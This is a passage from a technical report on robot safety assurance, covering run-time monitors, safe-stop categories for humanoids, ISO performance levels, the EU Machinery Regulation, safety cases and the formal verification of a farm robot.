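| Physical cars (30, 60, 90 frames) | 25–41% | 27–37% | 37–48% |

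Earlier warnings give the robot more time to react but are less reliable. At the longest prediction range, every detector missed more than a quarter of the unsafe situations. Mao and colleagues conclude that forecasting first works better over long ranges, but their combined accuracy score shows this clearly only for the racing car. For the other two systems, the best forecasting detector ties with a simple one.

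The estimated probabilities were much more trustworthy. The researchers sorted the estimates into groups and used conformal prediction to bound the error in each group's average. The bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time, and they held 96% to 98.5% of the time. For the racing car, the average bound was about 9 percentage points, so an estimate of 85% meant a true chance between 76% and 94%.

A detector can give well-calibrated probabilities and still miss failures. If 80% of all runs are safe, a detector that outputs an 80% chance of safety for every run is perfectly calibrated but can't pick out the dangerous ones. The bounds also apply to the average of a group, so an engineer can't use them to determine whether a particular car is about to leave the track.

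Distorted images made the detectors far worse. The network that judges whether a racing-car image is safe wrongly passed 0.4% of unsafe images under normal conditions, but 53% when the images were badly distorted forecasts. The researchers reduced this to 7% by showing the network several altered copies of each image and adjusting it until its answers agreed. This adjustment makes the answers consistent but not necessarily correct, and it lowered the rate for the pole only from 22% to 17%.

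Training also requires many examples of failure. The researchers chose simulated systems partly because records of real driving contain few safety violations. Labelling over 10,000 images for the physical cars took 5 to 10 hours.

### Alarms for large robot models

Engineers can build a similar detector for a vision-language-action model without collecting failures. They record how unusual the model's internal numbers are during successful runs, much as Majumdar and colleagues did with edited images before deployment. They then use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold, for example at the 95th-lowest of 99 scores. At most 5% of future successful runs should set off a false alarm. The method does not limit how many failures the detector misses, because the threshold is based only on successes.

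A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a robot that rarely fails. Suppose 100 of the hospital robot's next 100,000 deliveries would end in a failure and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms, or about 55 for each correct alarm. Staff who have to answer the alarms will soon stop checking them carefully.

The timing of an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. The hospital robot takes 1.1 s to stop from full speed, so an alarm raised half a second before contact counts toward the detection rate but comes too late to keep the robot from hitting the person.

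### When the monitor and the controller share their sensors

If the laser misses a patient, the network will keep the robot moving and the monitor will not stop it. Woodman and colleagues describe a similar case in which a speed sensor reads too low. The controller speeds the robot up to compensate, and the safety layer, which uses the same sensor, detects nothing wrong. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a robot maker explains that a humanoid first has to recognise a person as a human, "not a stone pillar", before it can make itself safe.

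One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type. A diagram of which rules depend on which sensors shows where this matters most. In one example by the Bristol team, five of the six rules depend on a single sensor, so its failure would disable all five.

Another remedy is to make recognition unnecessary by treating every object as a person who might start walking. The robot must then drive more slowly. In the middle of a corridor with walls a metre away on either side, the hospital robot could drive at only 0.46 m/s. If the monitor has a verified map of the walls, it can exclude them and apply the strict rule only to things that aren't on the map. The robot still has to detect the object, so the objection still applies to anything that every sensor misses. But showing that a laser detects solid objects is easier than showing that a network recognises every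 patient.

### When stopping is dangerous

The Safety Protection System treats stopping as the safest response to any error. This is usually right for a slow robot on wheels, except when, for example, the robot would block an emergency bed or a nurse is walking close behind it. It is wrong for a robot arm pouring from a kettle, because an arm that freezes halfway keeps pouring.

Machinery standards define three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a category 1 stop brakes the machine and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brakes it and leaves the power on. A category 0 stop is the simplest fallback and the easiest to verify, but it makes a humanoid collapse. An earlier version of Agility's humanoid Digit weighs about 65 kg. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 570 joules, compared with 32 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at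 1 m/s. Standing still is therefore a safe state for a humanoid only if it can also keep its balance.

Digit's emergency stop is category 1, meaning that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). When Digit 5 detects somebody, it can move aside, stand still or sit down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026).

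Kneeling is a sensible fallback because a lower robot has less far to fall. But to meet the Simplex condition, the robot must finish kneeling before anyone is within reach of a fall. Digit 5 is about 1.8 m tall, so it could hit someone up to 1.8 m away if it toppled. If kneeling takes 2 seconds, a person walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in that time, so the robot has to start while they are still 4.8 m away. Someone who stepped out from a corner 3 m away and walked toward it would be within reach before the robot finished kneeling.

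Kneeling also requires working motors, joint sensors and balance software, so a humanoid's fallback is a complicated controller that somebody has to verify. A wheeled robot's fallback can be little more than a brake. Designers could make the humanoid's fallback easier to verify by using joints that lock when the power fails, or a wheeled base.

The public safety case for Digit 5 is incomplete. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer would say only that the robot uses several types of vision-based sensor, and the company is still compiling its safety file. Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. A video of one successful kneel doesn't show how often the robot fails to detect a person, or whether it can kneel in time while carrying a 50-pound load.

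### Tasks that no distance can describe

A distance monitor can be much simpler than the controller because a collision is easy to define. A rule such as "don't mix bleach with ammonia" is harder to enforce because the monitor has to identify both liquids, perhaps from a label that faces away from the camera, and detect that the robot is about to combine them. For a robot that accepts any instruction, the monitor may need to be nearly as capable as the controller, which would make it too complex to verify.

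Mao and colleagues limit their detector to dangers that are visible in the images and can be recognised from a single state. Woodman and colleagues expected that robots that learn and adapt would have too many possible interactions to analyse by hand, and in 2012 they knew of no software that could do the analysis.

Checking an action can be easier than choosing it. A monitor doesn't need a model of cooking to block a robot from handing any food to a small child. This rule also blocks harmless food, which may be acceptable in a hospital but not in a nursery at lunchtime.

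Developers could instead use a second large model as the monitor. If each model misses 5% of hazards and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of hazards. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the monitor misses half of the hazards that the controller misses, both will miss 2.5%, ten times as many. Developers can measure this overlap by testing both models on the same set of hazards, but only for hazards that somebody has thought to include.

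## Standards, law and the assembled safety case

A hospital that buys a delivery robot can't repeat the maker's proofs, simulations and trials, so it relies on the maker's declaration that the robot meets the law, sometimes backed by an outside assessor's certificate. Both documents usually refer to standards, which set out what a safety analysis has to include. Although standards aren't laws, companies have to comply if customers or regulators demand certification, as Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told a conference on humanoid robots (reported by ZDNet Korea, February 2026).

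### What the standards require

ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, requires the maker to define the machine's uses, users and surroundings, identify the hazards, and estimate each risk from its severity and likelihood. If a risk is too high, the maker must reduce it first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards, and only then by warning people.

Halving the hospital robot's top speed is a design change. It cuts the gap needed to stop for a person from 2.25 m to 1.08 m, and this doesn't depend on anyone reading the warning label. The laser and brakes are safeguards.

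More specific standards build on this one. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Its first part is for the company that makes the robot and its second is for whoever builds it into a work cell, since an arm that is harmless by itself may be dangerous when it holds a blade. The revision incorporated the formula for keeping robots and people apart. It also added cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can change a robot's speed limit can injure someone.

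The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable robots that assist movement, and robots that carry people. The hospital robot resembles a mobile servant, but its maker might also consult ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

### Performance levels

A *safety function* is something like "brake when a person is too close". ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of the control system that carries it out:

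| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The maker finds the required level by asking how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. The hospital robot could break a frail patient's hip and meets people all day, but it moves at 1 m/s, so most people can avoid it. The required level is therefore d, though it would be e if people couldn't avoid the robot.

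If 200 such robots each work 5,000 hours a year, a braking function at the limit for level d would fail dangerously about once a year across the fleet. Someone would be hurt only if they were in the robot's path before the fault was detected.

A performance level covers failures of the control system but is little evidence that the safety function is the right one. A robot that brakes reliably whenever someone is within 1 m could reach level e and still hit people if it needs more than 1 m to stop.

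### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

An emergency stop that cuts the power would make a humanoid collapse, so ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need power to stay upright. It will cover such robots however many legs or wheels they have, because experts couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is.

ISO approved the project in May 2025. By February 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, and they aimed to publish the standard around May 2028. Franklin called that schedule fast for a standard, but Agility plans to give customers early access to its humanoid Digit 5 about a year before then. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

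Until the standard appears, a humanoid's maker can still follow ISO 12100. The maker has to work out for itself how far people must stay from a robot that might fall, and justify that distance to its customers.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the European Union must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Makers of most machines can check their own compliance, but six categories need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover machine learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, whether sold separately as components or built into machines.

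The Regulation defines 38 terms, but not "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in the hospital clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a network does if its maker trained it once and then fixed its weights.

The European Union defines a "safety function" as "a function that serves to fulfil a protective measure". A learned detector that the hospital robot's brakes depend on performs a safety function, but a neural network that chooses the route probably doesn't if a laser and a hand-written rule apply the brakes. The law therefore gives makers another reason to use a simple run-time monitor.

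For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Regulation's technical annex requires a control system that keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space. The control system must also record data on safety-related decisions and let people correct the machine at any time. The first requirement is a bound on the reachable set. The maker has to show that learning can't take the machine outside the permitted space, but doesn't have to predict what the machine will learn.

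Changing a robot after it is sold may require a new assessment. The law defines a "substantial modification" as a change that is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer", affects safety, and requires new protective measures. A software update that the maker planned therefore doesn't count, even if it makes the robot less safe. Waymo's school-bus failures followed an ordinary release of its own software. Cars come under other laws, but a robot maker could make the same mistake, so its safety analysis needs a stricter rule for updates than this definition.

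### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Without this change, a robot with a learned safety function would have come under both laws. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a report from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, the amendment exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027.

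Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo", because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as training data. The gap is real, but moving machinery out of the AI Act didn't create most of it. The same amendment also postponed those duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in other regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Machinery would be worse off than those products if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker requirements. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will still apply to AI.

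Several industry associations wanted to postpone outside assessment of learned safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission settles its guidance on them. The trade union confederation ETUC opposed this. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity rules because the relevant standards weren't expected until late 2026. In August 2026, EUROGIP still listed the Machinery Regulation's starting date as January 2027.

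### Claims, arguments and evidence

A maker could comply with every clause of a standard and still have evidence that doesn't fit together. For example, the proof might rely on brakes that the trials never tested. A *safety case* makes explicit how the evidence fits together. It consists of claims about the robot, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence is enough.

The top claim for the hospital robot might be "the robot is acceptably safe to deliver medicines and linen in this hospital's corridors". One claim beneath it is that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. The proof of passive safety supports this claim, but only under certain assumptions, so each assumption becomes a claim that needs its own evidence:

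| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if the claims below are true | Mathematical proof |
| The brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² | Tests with a full load on every type of floor, wet and dry |
| The laser detects anyone in the robot's path | Trials with wheelchairs, walking frames and people behind trolleys |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | Measurements in the corridors during visiting hours |
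| The installed program matches the program in the proof | Code checks and a run-time monitor |

If even one visitor runs, the fourth claim is false. The maker then has to change the robot, restrict where it works, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the same five reports were just collected in a folder, people could miss this problem, because nobody would have to state what the corridor measurements must show for the proof to apply.

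*Verification of deciding requirements*, University of York guidance by Gleirscher and Calinescu, lists similar assumptions for a controller that protects factory workers. The sensors must work dependably, the machines must respond to commands, and there must be "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour". The guidance covers sensors and machines in separate entries, but what counts as "outrageous" is a matter of judgement. Climbing over a fence might seem outrageous to an engineer but routine to a worker who has dropped a tool behind it.

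### Guidance, and a published example

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products, mainly vehicles. It gives long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. It also requires an assessment by people independent of the developers, and measurements in service that could show a claim to be false.

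York has published two complementary guides. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, covers the whole robot and its surroundings, while AMLAS covers a machine-learning component inside the robot, from safety requirements and training data to testing and installation. An engineer might use SACE to conclude that the hospital robot has to detect a patient on the floor, and then use AMLAS to argue that the training images included enough patients on floors.

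After the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit published a framework for a safety case. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks and cars, bought the unit in 2021 and published its own version that year. The top claim in Aurora's version is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy.

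Aurora published the structure of the argument without the detailed evidence. An outsider can use it to spot a missing claim, but can't tell whether the vehicles satisfy the claims it includes. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to safety cases more generally because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British inquiry in 2009 found this problem in the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that had caught fire in flight, killing 14 people. The safety case largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the fire risk.

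Independent reviewers help, especially if their job is to find reasons a claim might be false. They still need access to the test data, because a reviewer who sees only the argument, like Aurora's readers, can't check the evidence behind it.

### A complete analysis of a farm robot

*A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) covers the safety assurance of a farm robot from hazard analysis to run-time checks. The robot drives along rows of strawberry plants and treats them with ultraviolet light to control mildew. The light can injure people's eyes, so the robot has to react when somebody approaches.

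The hazard analysis identified the end of a row as critical, because the robot may fail to detect someone approaching from the side as it moves to the next row. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) modelled this situation in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*. They divided the robot's surroundings into a green zone beyond 7 m, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 m and a red zone within 3 m, and counted anyone who entered the red zone as injured.

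The model contains three kinds of person. A person who is determined to reach the robot always moves closer. A person who knows the risk decides to enter the green, yellow and red zones with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and so decides to enter all three 7.5% of the time. A less aware person does so 24.5% of the time.

The model also includes detectors of different quality. An ordinary one detects a person 40% of the time in the green zone and 70% in the yellow zone. If a person spends one step in each zone and the misses are independent, the detector misses them both times with probability 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If dark clothing causes both misses, the probability could be as high as 30%.

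The later study turned the hazards into five requirements, which depend on whether the person has had safety training:

| Zone | Trained person | Untrained person |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Sound an alarm | Sound an alarm and slow down |
| Yellow | Sound an alarm and slow down | Turn off the light and stop |
| Red | Turn off the light and stop | Turn off the light and stop |

Adam and colleagues modelled the safety controller as four connected parts. One receives detections and passes them on to the other three, which control the light, the speed and the alarm. A model checker verified within seconds that the right response always follows a detection within two units of time, and that the controller can't get stuck.

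The model check therefore exposed no design faults, although the study presents early discovery of such faults as a benefit of the method. But comparing the two studies reveals several possible problems that the check couldn't find:

- A trained person can walk through the yellow zone with the light still on. The robot turns it off only in the red zone, where the first study already counts the person as injured.
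- The first study's robot pauses for anyone it detects in the green or yellow zone. The second study's robot often doesn't, yet its detector had to meet a 70% accuracy threshold taken from the first study. Someone needs to recalculate that threshold for the new controller.
- The hazard analysis describes a robot that detects a person only within 3.6 m. At 1.5 m/s, that person reaches the red zone in 0.4 s, so two units of time must be shorter than that. The published check doesn't give the length of a unit in seconds.

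All three are problems with the requirements or their assumptions. The model checker worked correctly, because it only had to determine whether the controller satisfied the five requirements.

The team then put the controller on a real farm robot with a camera and a neural network that detects people. The network classified 94% of the laboratory images correctly, well above the threshold. But the treatment takes place at night, so the network must meet the threshold in a dark polytunnel. The team also tested the robot in a polytunnel with simulated light treatment, but did not report a failure rate for those trials.

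Finally, the team used software to turn requirements written in structured English into run-time monitors. If a monitor detects a violation, it can stop the robot or sound an alarm. The engineers can also use records of near misses to correct the model. A monitor could catch a controller that reacts too slowly to a detection, but it uses the same camera as the controller, so it would also miss any person the camera missed.

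### When a proof and a field test disagree

Suppose that during a trial, a visitor gets within 2 m of the farm robot while its light is on. The proof and the trial seem to contradict each other, but both can be correct. The robot's log shows where to look:

- If it contains no detection, the detector failed and the proof's assumption about sensing was false.
- If it contains a detection and a response within two units of time, the controller met its requirement but the requirement was too weak.
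- If it contains a detection and no timely response, the program or hardware doesn't match the model.

The safety case should keep both results. The proof still supports the claim "the robot responds in time *after it detects a person*", but it no longer supports "the light is off whenever a person is within 3 m". Engineers should mark the second claim as open and attach the failed trial as a *defeater*, the usual term for a recorded reason to doubt a claim. They should list every other claim that depends on the open one and say what the robot may do in the meantime. For example, the farm could allow treatment only when the polytunnel is locked. Whoever closes the defeater should record what changed and which new test supports closing it.

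A failed trial can reveal a false assumption that affects every run in similar conditions, so it would be wrong to average the two results or dismiss the trial as one failure among 300.

In the opposite conflict, trials go well but a model checker finds a counterexample. A few hundred clean trials don't refute it, because they could easily miss a rare failure. Engineers should try to reproduce the counterexample on the robot. If they can't, they have to find out which part of the model is unrealistic before they dismiss the counterexample.

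Some of these conflicts can be detected before anyone is hurt. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a simulated service robot. Researchers first proved the robot's passive safety, then added a monitor that checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

### Updating a safety case automatically

A safety case updated by hand soon goes out of date when the robot's software is released monthly. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes software that labels each formal check with the identifier of its requirement, then uses the identifier to attach the result to the right claim. Its examples include the controller for a painting robot that charges paint particles with high voltage.

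*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending such updates over the robot's whole life. Labels would link each claim to a model, a run-time monitor and an estimate of the cost of new evidence. The software would reopen a claim if a monitor found that an assumption was false, or if confidence in the claim fell below a set level such as 95%. After a software update, it would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would decide which to prove or test again first.

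If a brake test measured the hospital robot's deceleration at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², it would reopen both the claim about the brakes and the claim that a gap of 2.25 m is enough, since the robot would need 2.75 m.

So far, the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment, and tried it on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. When an engineer saves the file of formal requirements, the program runs a probabilistic model checker and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case. People still have to add the labels and link the results from a second model checker. The program reacts to changes in the requirements file, so an engineer who edits only the model may have to save the requirements file again to trigger an update.

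Automatic updates can also carry a mistake straight into the safety case. One requirement for the nuclear robot is that warning-level radiation always makes it switch to a cautious mode. The published formula is

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[F\,(\text{radiation} = \text{warning} \land \text{mode} = \text{caution})]$$

This means something different: that every mission eventually includes a warning-level reading with the robot in cautious mode. With the model's own probabilities, about 63% of missions finish without any raised reading, so the formula is false even if the robot always reacts correctly. A formula closer to the requirement would be

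$$P_{\ge 1}\,[G\,(\text{radiation} = \text{warning} \rightarrow F\,\text{mode} \in \{\text{caution}, \text{emergency}\})]$$

which also allows for radiation that rises to the critical level before the robot has switched. The program can rerun either formula after every change, but a person has to notice that the first one doesn't match the claim written beside it.
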